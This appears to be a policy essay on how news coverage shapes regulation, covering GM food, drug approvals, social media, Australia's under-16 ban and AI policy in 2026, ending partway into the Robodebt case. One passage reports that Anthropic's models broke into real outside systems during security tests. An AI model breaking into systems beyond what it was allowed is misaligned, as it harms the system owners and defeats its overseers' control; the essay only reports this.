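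This limited which objections regulators would later consider. When the FDA reviewed a hormone that raises cows' milk yields, it ruled that its decision could not take into account social and economic effects, such as the possible ruin of small dairy farms. It approved the hormone in 1993 without requiring a label on milk from treated cows.

The Times and the Post together published 26 articles on plant biotechnology in 1986 and 31 in 1987, and then fewer than 20 a year for most of the 1990s. Nisbet and Huge conclude that industry and scientists could make the decisions in private because the press paid so little attention. Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002), in *Biotechnology and the American Media*, examined coverage of biotechnology in general in the New York Times and Newsweek from 1970 to 1999 and found it overwhelmingly positive, with heavy emphasis on scientific progress and economic prospects.

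Quiet coverage probably made the framework easier to adopt and keep, but it probably wasn't the reason for it. The administration had its own reasons, since it preferred deregulation and feared that Congress would pass a special biotechnology law. The framework also helped keep coverage quiet, because it ensured that most decisions would be agency approvals, which make dull news.

The framework is still decent evidence that early praise leads to lasting, lenient oversight, because it survived the alarmed coverage that came later. But it may also have lasted because it worked. *The state of the 'GMO' debate* reports that major scientific institutions accept that food from GM crops is as safe as any other food. If they are right, the early American rules were lenient about a food risk that turned out to be small, though this is weaker evidence about the social and economic effects that the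 rules excluded.

Limited coverage can also help loosen existing rules. Wisconsin repealed its ban on new nuclear plants in 2016. *No conflict, no coverage* (2018), based on interviews with political and nuclear-industry public relations staff, describes a concerted effort to frame the repeal and says the press missed the story.

### Why StarLink changed so little

StarLink was a type of corn containing an insect-killing protein. The EPA had approved it only for animal feed, because of concern that the protein might cause allergies in people. In 2000 an environmentalist named Larry Bohlen suspected that farmers and processors were mixing it with ordinary corn, so a coalition of campaign groups sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink in them. Bohlen then searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be receptive and chose Marc Kaufman of the Washington Post.

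Kaufman checked the claims with government scientists, and the Post ran the story on its second page on September 18, 2000. Four days later Kraft recalled the taco shells nationwide. Other companies recalled millions of boxes, and Aventis, which had developed StarLink, dismissed three senior executives from its crop division. Estimates put its losses at $100 million. In December reporters revealed that the EPA had known about the contamination as early as 1997.

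Few focusing events offer better material for news coverage, yet American regulation changed only incrementally. Congress paid little attention, and a bill to require labels on GM food failed every year through 2005.

Nisbet and Huge offer several reasons. The story competed with a disputed presidential election, and the two newspapers ran only 155 articles on plant biotechnology in 2000, eight of them on the front page. Business reporters wrote the largest share of the coverage in that period, and they treated StarLink as a problem for food companies. The 1986 framework had also left campaigners with few friendly officials outside the three agencies.

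The election can't be the whole explanation. In the same year, the two newspapers ran 463 articles about defective Firestone tires, and Congress passed a tire safety law about four weeks before the vote. The tires had killed people, but American health agencies considered StarLink's allergy risk minimal, according to *Mass media framing of biotechnology news* (Marks, Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, 2007). Lawmakers may have done little about StarLink because nobody could identify a victim. The effects of coverage and harm are hard to separate here, since a death would have produced both more articles and a better reason to legislate.

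### Britain in 1999

Until 1996 British newspapers were mostly favorable to biotechnology, and shoppers bought genetically modified (GM) tomato paste with little objection. That March the health minister announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease (BSE). In the autumn American soya arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could no longer easily avoid GM ingredients.

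*The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for Parliament by Durant and Lindsey (2000), describes what happened next. In August 1998 the food scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. His institute suspended him for publicizing results that other scientists had not reviewed. On February 12, 1999, the Guardian published a letter, organized by an environmental group, from about 20 scientists who supported him. GM food then stayed on the front pages for seven to ten days.

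Durant and Lindsey found that the usual difference between tabloids and serious newspapers mattered less than whether a paper was campaigning. The Daily Mail, the Mirror and the Independent on Sunday openly campaigned against GM food or for labels on it, and the Guardian and others did so less openly. The Times and the Telegraph reported the news without campaigning. On February 16, 1999, the Mirror called Tony Blair "The Prime Monster" for saying that he ate GM food, while the Telegraph reported that Blair had given GM foods his "blessing". Before February, about a third of the articles in the campaigning papers were commentary, compared with none in the others.

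The two groups published similar amounts about GM food, according to *Science in the Media*, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's summary of the study. That would have allowed a useful test of framing separately from volume, if anyone had compared how opinion changed among Times readers and Guardian readers. Durant and Lindsey studied the articles but did not survey their readers.

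Britain fits Nisbet and Huge's model much better than the United States does. On the two days when the story broke, political reporters wrote 45% of the British news articles, general reporters 18%, and science reporters none. In the American newspapers at the time of StarLink, political and general reporters together wrote about 15% of the news articles.

However, the politicians acted before the story reached the front pages. In the first days of February, the Conservative opposition broke with the parties' long agreement on biotechnology and called for a moratorium. The Mail had been hostile for months but announced its campaign on February 6, and the scientists' letter came six days later. Durant and Lindsey conclude that the letter "did not cause" the debate but "occasioned it", and that another trigger might have done the same. They also doubt that editors would have campaigned without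 believing that their readers already agreed. The Mail and the Express were competing for circulation at the time.

By the time the study appeared in May 2000, the government had reformed the rules for releasing GM crops and tightened many of them, and commercial planting had become less likely. But ministers had begun a review of biotechnology regulation and promised a new food safety agency before the worst headlines, so the coverage probably sped up and toughened a reform that was already under way.

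### What happened to public opinion

The 1999 debate also gave researchers a rare chance to test the theory of the social amplification of risk. There is usually no survey from before a hazard attracts heavy coverage, because nobody knows in advance which hazard will. *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) compared attitudes in February 1998, before the heavy coverage, with those in March 1999, soon after its peak, and in July 2000.

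In this research, perceived risk rose and fell with the coverage, as the theory predicts, while perceived benefits stayed low. Frewer and colleagues describe the drop in perceived benefits as apparently permanent. That is a strong claim for a result that rests on a survey 16 months after the peak, but 16 months is still much longer than the few minutes over which the AI framing experiments measured opinion.

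Perceived risk may also have fallen because British food companies were rapidly removing GM ingredients from their products in 1999, and shoppers who believed the shelves were now free of GM food had less to worry about. That would explain why perceived benefits stayed low, since nobody was seeing any. Surveys at three points in one country cannot separate this effect from that of declining coverage.

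Trust in the regulators did not change, although social amplification can include lost trust and the front pages had been hostile for weeks. Trust may already have been too low to fall much further. A poll taken just before the letter found that most people did not trust ministers to make the right decisions about food safety.

### Medicine and farming

People have generally liked medical treatments made with genetic engineering better than GM food. British respondents were typically about twice as likely to accept genetic tests and engineered vaccines as GM crops or foods. Since the techniques overlap, the comparison gives some idea of whether news coverage accounts for the difference.

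Marks and colleagues collected 750 articles on three contested medical uses (gene therapy, human cloning and animal-to-human transplants) and 1,251 on agriculture. The articles came from the London Times, the Sunday Times and the Washington Post between 1990 and 2001. A computer counted words and phrases about benefits and those about dreaded risks, such as "Pandora's box" or "armies of clones".

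| Mentions of benefits for each mention of a dreaded risk | Medical uses | Agricultural uses |
|---|---|---|
| London Times and Sunday Times | 4.06 | 1.04 |
| Washington Post | 1.98 | 0.86 |

A ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the coverage was balanced, because the computer counted every kind of benefit but only the frightening risks. The comparisons are more useful, and they show that papers in both countries covered medicine more favourably, which matches public opinion. Marks and colleagues say that the coverage could have helped to create that opinion but that their figures can't show it. Most people could see without a newspaper that a sick person gains directly from a new treatment and can refuse it, whereas a shopper in 1998 gained little from GM soya and could hardly avoid it.

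The Washington Post was more negative about GM food than the London papers were, yet American rules were looser. The tone of a country's leading newspapers is therefore a poor guide to its regulation. The sample included only British papers that did not campaign against GM food, so it may understate how hostile the British press was as a whole. The Times stayed fairly balanced during the Pusztai affair, but this did not protect GM food from political opposition.

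The same event could also receive different coverage in different countries. The Post stressed the risks when an American volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, but only 3 of 123 gene therapy stories in the London papers mentioned his death. The London papers did not cover StarLink at all. Of the events Marks and colleagues tracked, only a study suggesting that pollen from GM corn could kill monarch butterflies clearly made coverage more negative in both countries.

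### Whether coverage caused Europe's stricter rules

The European Union set up a system for labeling and tracing GM products in 1998, which in effect stopped many American imports. The United States brought a case at the World Trade Organization in 2003, and the EU approved a few products the next year, while 30 others were still waiting. The surge in British newspaper coverage came later than the labeling system, so it can't have caused that system, but it may have helped keep the moratorium in place.

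Other causes would have pushed Europe toward strict rules even without the news coverage. Mad cow disease had made people doubt official assurances about food, and a quarter of British articles on GM food in the weeks before February 1999 mentioned the disease. Friends of the Earth, the Consumers' Association and the organic farmers' Soil Association had spent two years building a coalition. Consumer, labor and environmental groups also had more access to decisions in several European countries, where they took part early and officials treated genetic modification as a process that needed its own rules.

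News coverage is hard to separate from nearly all of these causes. Most people learned about mad cow disease from the news, and campaigners gained influence partly by getting news coverage. Nisbet and Huge acknowledge this, writing that attention and framing "both reflect and shape where an issue is decided". They tested their model on only one subject in two American newspapers, and they are unsure whether it applies in Europe, where the line between expert agencies and open politics is less clear.

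Coverage seems to matter most when campaigners can already take their issue to another venue. British campaigners had an opposition party willing to take up their cause and a government anxious about food scares. Bohlen had a better story but no promising venue to take it to. Whether press attention also makes an agency work faster on the issues it keeps is a separate question.

Coverage had a quicker and clearer effect on companies. Kraft recalled its taco shells four days after the Post's story, whereas Congress never passed a labeling bill in response. British supermarkets and manufacturers dropped GM ingredients within months. These companies were protecting sales, since worried shoppers could buy another brand. A public body that uses AI faces much less of this pressure because people claiming benefits can't go to a different welfare office. Alarmed coverage of its software would have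 to work mainly through lawmakers, regulators and courts.

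## How press attention moves lawmakers and regulators

No legislator has time to check how every benefits office uses its software. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described two ways that the US Congress can supervise agencies. In a "police patrol" system, members of Congress look for problems by inspecting samples of an agency's work. In a "fire alarm" system, they give citizens and interest groups ways to find out what an agency is doing and to complain about it, and then wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members prefer fire alarms, which take up little of their time and let them take credit for helping the people who complain. Congress may therefore be supervising its agencies even if it rarely inspects them.

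News stories are among the fire alarms that take legislators the least effort to use. The 700 honest claimants in the imaginary county don't know one another, and a reporter may be the first person to show a legislator that they all have the same problem. But people can't report a harm they haven't noticed, so if caseworkers gradually stop checking the software's flags, a legislature that relies on complaints won't hear about it until something goes badly wrong.

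Congress also monitors agencies more than this account suggests. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite research showing that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, partly because oversight makes their chairs look good to interest groups and voters. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) likewise concludes that Congress oversees agencies much more often than scholars had thought, partly to send signals. Press coverage may therefore affect which agency Congress oversees more than how much oversight it conducts.

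### Why politicians react to the news

Lawmakers and regulators mostly don't react to press attention. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006) point out in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* that there is too much news, on too many subjects, for politicians to respond to more than a little of it.

When politicians respond to news coverage, they are often responding to what they expect voters to think. They treat the news as a stand-in for public opinion, especially when they have no polls on the subject. Their belief about voters is enough to make them act, even though it may be wrong. *Media, political agendas and public policy* (van Aelst, 2014) describes research on members of the Israeli parliament, whose beliefs about the media's power over the public affected what they did in parliament and how hard they tried to get into the news.

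The small effects found in framing experiments therefore don't limit how much coverage can affect policy. An article about the 700 claimants might barely change its readers' views on regulation, but a minister who expects it to anger them could still suspend the software that afternoon.

Politicians also use the news to talk to one another. Van Aelst gives the example of Tony Blair, who made his case for the Iraq War in public partly to persuade his own party's MPs. Opposition parties mostly take up bad news, which gives them something to attack, while governing parties use good news to defend their record. A story raising alarm about welfare software would probably reach parliament through the opposition, as the British GM food story did in 1999.

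Walgrave and Van Aelst expect press coverage to have the largest effects on new issues, where politicians have no settled position, and on issues that people can't observe for themselves. Negative stories and stories with a clear problem and remedy should also have more effect. AI in public offices fits most of this description. But coverage produces little action when several bodies share responsibility for an issue. Responsibility for a benefits office's software may be split among the office, its auditor, a privacy regulator and the county council.

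### Statements, hearings and binding decisions

Walgrave and Van Aelst reviewed 19 studies of whether the media influence politicians' priorities. Eight found a strong influence, four a considerable one, three a weak one and four hardly any. They attribute much of the disagreement to differences in what each researcher counted as a political response.

Responses to press attention can be symbolic, such as a speech, a press release or a hearing, or binding, such as a law, a fine, a ban or a change in spending. Every study that found a strong influence had counted symbolic responses. Many of these researchers studied the public statements of American presidents, who choose their words for the news, so a match with the headlines is unsurprising. Researchers who looked at laws or budgets found much less influence. Van Aelst mentions only one possible exception on budgets, a 2003 study of American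 foreign aid.

Walgrave and Van Aelst also sort responses by speed. They expect fast symbolic responses and slow binding ones to be common. They expect fast binding responses to be rare because few politicians can make a sweeping decision at short notice. Slow symbolic responses should be rarer still because nobody gains much from a late gesture.

Hearings don't fit neatly into the division between symbolic and binding responses. They bind nobody, but the 1972 American hearings on reactor cooling systems damaged the Atomic Energy Commission so badly that they helped end it. A symbolic response can also lead to a binding one, which researchers will miss if they stop counting after a few months.

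Most of the evidence comes from time series. Researchers count the stories and the speeches or parliamentary questions on an issue each week or month, then check whether one rises before the other. But when a flood produces headlines on Monday and speeches on Tuesday, the speeches might have happened without the headlines. Politicians also supply much of the news. Walgrave and Van Aelst describe an early study of three American safety laws in which the New York Times followed the Senate's work instead of prompting it.

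Experiments on officials are rare. Walgrave and Van Aelst describe one from 1983 in which policymakers who had watched a television news report considered its subject more important and government action more urgent. Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues, who ran the experiment, also traced how the report led to policy changes. They concluded that the journalists' direct contact with congressional staff, which a study of readers can't detect, had mattered more than any public outcry.

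Press coverage can speed up a decision or slow it down. Interviews with American policymakers in the 1980s suggested that intense, critical coverage moved decisions to more senior officials and made them decide before they were ready. More recent work on Congress, which van Aelst also reviews, found that attention can delay a bill because it brings out opponents and makes compromise harder. Sponsors of AI bills may therefore have reason to avoid press attention.

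Some evidence suggests that the framing of coverage, as well as its amount, can affect binding decisions. In the late 1990s, American newspapers began to frame the death penalty around innocent people on death row. Baumgartner and colleagues argued that this shift contributed to a decline in death sentences. However, juries and prosecutors make those decisions, and they may have been responding directly to the exonerations.

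During election campaigns, the media follow the parties more than they lead them. Research cited by Walgrave and Van Aelst found that parties generated almost 85% of campaign stories in Australia.

### How regulators protect their reputations

Regulators don't face voters, but they worry about what people think of them. Maor's *Taking Stock* reviews research that explains much of what agencies do by their need to protect their reputations. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter advises anyone trying to understand a regulator to "look at the audience, and look at the threats". People may doubt whether an agency gets results, protects the public, has the necessary skills or follows proper procedure, and staff under attack have to choose which to defend.

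The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best-known example. If it approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, withdrawing the drug won't repair the agency's reputation and may damage it further, since withdrawal amounts to admitting a mistake. The agency therefore has good reason to wait for more evidence, but waiting also harms its reputation if patients are well organized and newspapers are writing about their disease. In a 2002 article, Carpenter modeled this tradeoff mathematically and found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease they treated received more media coverage.

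Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) measured a similar relationship in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, using 766 new drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000. For each disease, they counted the Washington Post stories, excluding obituaries, that mentioned it in the years up to the application. An extra 289 stories (one standard deviation) were associated with a review 8.7 months shorter, a large difference given that approved drugs took 24.6 months on average. The relationship held after they controlled for how common and how deadly the disease was and how much money its patient groups had. Which party controlled Congress or the White House made no reliable difference.

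The estimate is less reliable than it looks. Missing data on many diseases cut the sample by about a third. An extra 289 stories is also far more than most diseases get. The average disease in the sample received about 70 mentions in 1995, while the most heavily covered received 2,948, so a few famous diseases such as AIDS may account for much of the result. The reported spread around that average is larger than is arithmetically possible, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

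Carpenter and colleagues counted stories published before the application, so quick approvals could not have caused the coverage. But AIDS activists put pressure on the FDA and on newspapers at the same time, so even a precise estimate would not show that the stories sped up the reviews. The researchers treat coverage partly as a sign of how well patients have organized, and they left separating the effects of coverage and organizing to later work.

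If the effect is real, press attention can loosen scrutiny as well as tighten it. The Post's stories were about diseases, and readers who worry about a disease want the drug soon. Stories about a dangerous drug would presumably lead to closer scrutiny. For the same reason, stories about welfare fraud might hurry the county into buying its software, while stories about the 700 claimants might make it slow down.

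Deadlines have a similar effect. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter explained that missing a deadline on a drug mainly harms the FDA's reputation, because investors, analysts and patient groups start to complain. He wanted Congress to consider the quality of reviews, not only their speed.

Maor, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom (2013), in *Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence*, analyzed how Israel's banking regulator responded to public comments from 1998 to mid-2009. The regulator tended to stay silent on subjects where its reputation was strong and on those outside its authority. It answered when criticism concerned its core work in areas where its reputation was weaker or still forming.

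In *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication*, Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom (2015) looked at what the regulator said when it did answer critics between 1996 and 2012. It tended to deny claims that its rules were excessive. When critics called its rules too lenient, it was more likely to admit a problem, but it mostly blamed others.

Most regulators are new to AI and their reputations on it are still forming, so by this reasoning they should answer their critics often. A privacy regulator accused of ignoring the county's fraud software would probably agree that something had gone wrong and point to the supplier or the county. That official acknowledgment might help the claimants a little. But the evidence comes from one agency in one country, and it concerns what the regulator said, not whether it changed any rule. Maor quotes critics who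 argue that such communication offers only short-term, symbolic solutions. He replies that some of it is part of a long effort to build a reputation, which can change how staff behave as well as how outsiders see the agency.

### Social media from 2011 to 2018

Press coverage of social media was celebratory around 2011. Time named Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, its Person of the Year for 2010. When protesters in Egypt forced out President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, many journalists called it a Facebook or Twitter revolution. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee who ran one of the protest pages, told CNN that the way to free a society was to give it internet access. Sceptics included the writer Evgeny Morozov, who warned that dictators could use the same tools.

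Regulators sometimes acted in those years even while press coverage was admiring. In November 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Facebook, which it accused of sharing information that users had been told would stay private. The company agreed to 20 years of privacy audits, though few people outside the field noticed.

Leniency in the same period proved harder to undo. In 2012 the FTC let Facebook buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app, without conditions. The agency sued to reverse the purchase in 2020, after opinion had turned, and lost in a federal district court in November 2025. The judge held that the market had changed so much that Facebook's parent company, Meta, no longer had a monopoly. Admiring coverage may have made the 2012 decision easier, but officials also had ordinary reasons to allow the deal, since Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue.

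After the 2016 American election, reporters turned their attention to false news stories and to Russian accounts posing as American ones. In the autumn of 2017, Congress called lawyers from Facebook, Twitter and Google to testify. Senators also proposed a law to make online political advertisements more transparent, but Congress did not pass it.

In March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Within a month Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before Congress. The Guardian had published the main points of the story in December 2015, when it reported that Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using the firm's Facebook data. Facebook asked the firm to delete the data, and little else happened. The 2018 reports had a whistleblower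 and a far higher count of affected users, but the main difference may have been that people were by then ready to believe the worst about Facebook.

Most of the binding results came from rules and campaigns that already existed. In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking a privacy settlement reached when press coverage was still admiring. California passed a privacy law in June 2018, but the property developer Alastair Mactaggart had already been collecting signatures to put a similar measure to voters. Congress held hearings but passed no general privacy law.

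The European Union's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, two months after the scandal, but reporting on the scandal did not prompt it. The EU had adopted the regulation in 2016.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Australia went further than any other country. In May 2024, News Corp Australia, which owns many of the country's largest newspapers, launched a campaign called "Let Them Be Kids" demanding that the government bar children under 16 from social media. Parliament passed a law to do so at the end of November, about six months later. Walgrave and Van Aelst expect such fast and binding responses to be rare.

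The newspapers' campaign met little resistance. By the start of May, the federal government had promised to pay for a trial of age checks, and South Australia's premier, Peter Malinauskas, had asked a former chief justice to work out how a state ban might operate. The opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised a ban in June, and a poll in November found 77% of Australians in favor. The campaign probably affected the speed of the law and perhaps the choice of 16 as the age. Some kind of law was likely even without the campaign, because both main parties and most parents supported a ban.

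News Corp also had money at stake, because Meta had announced in March 2024 that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news. This makes it hard to treat the coverage as an independent cause, since the publisher was in a dispute with one of the companies it wanted the government to restrict. It doesn't show that the editors were insincere, because many parents with no financial stake wanted the same restrictions.

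The evidence that social media harms children was less settled than it appeared in headlines. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation*, a bestseller published in March 2024, that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in mental illness among teenagers since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied in *Nature* that researchers had looked hard for large effects but found small or mixed ones.

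Much of the argument is about what kind of evidence counts. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. A small average association could still hide serious harm to a minority, and a correlation can't establish cause. Luca Braghieri, Roee Levy and Alexey Makarin used a stronger design, comparing American colleges that got Facebook at different times in its early years, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. But those students were adults using a much simpler website than today's.

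Neither side's evidence shows what a ban would do. In October 2024, more than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter that called a ban too blunt. The Senate committee examining the bill gave the public about one day to comment.

### What happened after the law took effect

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s came into force on December 10, 2025. Companies that systematically fail to keep under-16s from holding accounts can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents are not penalized. On July 31, 2026, the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's internet regulator, published its first figures from what The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) describes as a two-year study with a survey of more than 4,000 people.

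| Measure | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-16s with a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Under-16s using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The number of accounts fell by about a fifth, but the number of users fell by only about a twentieth. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reported that the fall in accounts was statistically significant on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reported that most children aged 10 to 15 were using social media as often as before, and that their parents knew less about it. If children now use these sites secretly or without an account, their parents may find it harder to help them when something goes wrong. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, noted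 no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, so they don't seem to have moved there instead.

Outlets framed the same figures differently on the same day. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) led with the drop in accounts, while most of the other outlets led with the eight in ten who were still online. The government took the more hopeful view and compared the law to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair about what to expect, since governments don't repeal a drinking age because some teenagers drink, but it doesn't show that this law works.

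A smaller study in the British Medical Journal found similar results. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia questioned 408 people aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and again three months later. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. About two-thirds of the participants had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or supply a photo. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's.

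Unlike the regulator's headline figures, that study included a comparison group of people over 16, whom the law does not restrict. Their daily use rose, while it stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. If use would have risen similarly in the younger groups without the law, the law reduced it by more than the raw figures suggest. But the study had only 408 people, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Use among the over-16s may also have risen because of their age.

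Australia's government announced plans in June 2026 to double the maximum fine, before the regulator had published its figures. At the end of July the regulator was still investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have all moved toward similar laws. They began before anyone knew whether Australia's law had reduced harm, and neither set of early results measures harm. Governments probably copied the policy because it was popular.

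### How governments frame AI

Governments frame issues too, and their framing limits which rules seem reasonable. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, compared American, European and Chinese policy documents from 2020 to early 2025 and found that each government described a different main problem.

| | Main problem | Preferred remedy | Example of softening |
|---|---|---|---|
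| United States | Rules that slow innovation | Existing law and voluntary guidance | President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety |
| European Union | Lack of public trust | Detailed rules based on risk | The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI |
| China | Threats to political and social stability | Control of content and of private platforms | Regulators weakened their 2023 rules on generative AI after companies objected |

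The imaginary benefits office would face different rules under each frame. European law treats software that helps decide who gets welfare as high-risk and requires checks before and during its use. An American claimant would have to rely mostly on general laws, such as those against discrimination. Chinese law gives people some rights against automated decisions but makes broad exceptions for state agencies.

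Mark and Morison argue that all three governments have nonetheless given innovation more weight and safeguards less since about 2024. The European Commission, for example, dropped its liability proposal days after it announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. If each government's frame decided its policy, three governments with different frames should not have weakened safeguards together. Competition between them and an investment boom are simpler explanations. A defender of framing could answer that a fourth frame, the race for economic advantage, had become dominant in all three places, and Mark and Morison's documents are consistent with either account.

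They also suggest that alarmed coverage in 2023 of the open letter calling for a pause and the warnings of extinction raised public concern and prompted ambitious rules. That may be true of Biden's October 2023 executive order, but not of the EU's AI Act as a whole, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. The alarm of 2023 more plausibly affected the Act's late additions on general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

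Biden's executive order on AI bound federal agencies, but it lasted only until January 2025. A president can issue an order quickly in response to the news, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

### The alarm of September 2026

In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported a surge in public attention to AI risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic had also disclosed four incidents since July in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests.

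The White House responded mostly with statements, and although Trump's tone changed, his position on binding rules apparently did not. On September 14, according to the Associated Press, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

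The EU's leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI on November 13, but much of it concerned how to build more computing centers.

Some binding decisions followed the surge, though they were mostly about other matters. On November 3 American voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures CNBC counted. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and pollution, which residents can see for themselves. A federal rule that took effect on November 19 aims to slow China down by requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply Chinese companies with substantial computing power.

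New state laws on AI safety will take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. Both came before the September headlines, though a reader who learns of them in January might connect the two. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July 2026, and New York's is older.

So far this looks like the pattern Walgrave and Van Aelst predicted, with quick symbolic responses and few quick binding ones. But three months is a short time. Australia took six months to pass its law, with both main parties in favor, and press attention in the autumn of 2026 could still contribute to a bill that Congress passes in 2027.

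### Why one episode cannot show cause

Even if Congress had passed a strict AI law in November, nobody could say with confidence that press coverage caused it. Officials could have learned about the break-ins from Anthropic or from their own security agencies, and the incidents themselves could have prompted both the law and the coverage.

The midterm elections also took place that autumn, on November 3, and parties usually drive the news during a campaign season. Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the same period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in November he outlined a law to regulate frontier labs. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would write rules to suit themselves. A law passed in those conditions might reflect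 public alarm, lobbying, a new balance of power in Congress or all three.

Coverage may still have had an effect, even though the response was weak. Without the headlines, Trump might never have set up a task force or spoken favorably about guardrails.

Press alarm came before an executive order with real obligations in 2023 and a task force in 2026. This is weak evidence that who holds office has more influence than press coverage, because the two years also differed in how capable AI was, how much money was at stake and how worried Washington was about China.

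A better test would use many decisions instead of one. American states consider hundreds of AI bills each year, and researchers could check whether bills fared worse when news of a distant hurricane displaced AI coverage just before a vote, much as COVID-19 displaced coverage of other risks. They would need to record hearings and statements separately from the laws passed.

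## What public bodies did when their own AI systems made the news

Lawmakers may take years to react to a negative news story about an AI system, but the public body that runs it can respond the same day by switching it off, defending it, adding a warning or saying nothing. Six well-known cases from the past decade include all of these responses.

Each delay in the table starts at the "breakthrough", when the harm became a major news story. The timing of the breakthrough is a judgment call in the slower cases, so a delay could be off by a few weeks.

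| System | First known warning | Breakthrough in the press | First official response | Decisive step | Delay from breakthrough to decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia (fixed rule) | 2014, government lawyers' advice | Late December 2016 | January 2017, pause and changes | November 2019, government stops relying on averages alone | 35 months |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands (risk model and strict rules) | 2014, challenges by parents and a lawyer | September 2018 | 2019, advisory committee | January 2021, cabinet resigns | 28 months |
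| Exam grades, England (statistical formula) | July 2020, committee of MPs | August 13, 2020 | August 17, 2020, reversal | The same | 4 days |
| Business chatbot, New York (language model) | None known | March 29, 2024 | By April 2, 2024, disclaimers | By February 4, 2026, city removes it | 22 months |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam (machine learning) | March 2022, advisory council's letter | June 2025 | Not applicable | November 2023, city stops the pilot | Stopped 18 months before |
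| Maven and the Minab strike, United States (targeting software) | Years earlier, an analyst's note | March 11, 2026 | March 2026, formal investigation | None by November 26, 2026 | Over 8 months so far |

The severity of the harm doesn't determine how quickly public bodies respond. English pupils with disappointing grades got an answer in four days, while the families of the children who died in Minab had none after eight months.

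### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme to recover overpaid benefits, which the press called Robodebt. The government presented it as a savings measure under the budget heading "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments".

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains the method, which was simple enough to do on paper. The department took a person's pay for the whole year from the tax office, divided it by 26, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. A shop worker who earned $26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six, would average $1,000 a fortnight, so her truthful reports of no income would look false. The department could then demand money back unless she sent in better records, possibly from six years earlier.

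Warnings about the robodebt scheme began well before it made the news. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department, had reservations in 2014 about proposing the scheme without testing it. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked about an automatic penalty in June 2016 and received a surge of complaints that October. In November the department's lawyers advised dropping a disputed debt of $2,495, partly because of the cost of defending it and partly because the averaging method might come up at a hearing. So the department was avoiding scrutiny before the press took much interest.

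Heavy coverage began in the last days of December, and some officials later said they had never experienced any so intense. On January 2, 2017, a minister's office wanted a "fact check" of a broadcast report, and a senior official asked colleagues how to "reinforce the Government's message". But the effort to respond also led Barry Jackson, who was running the department over the holidays, to ask which law allowed income averaging, after colleagues told him that staff had always done it.

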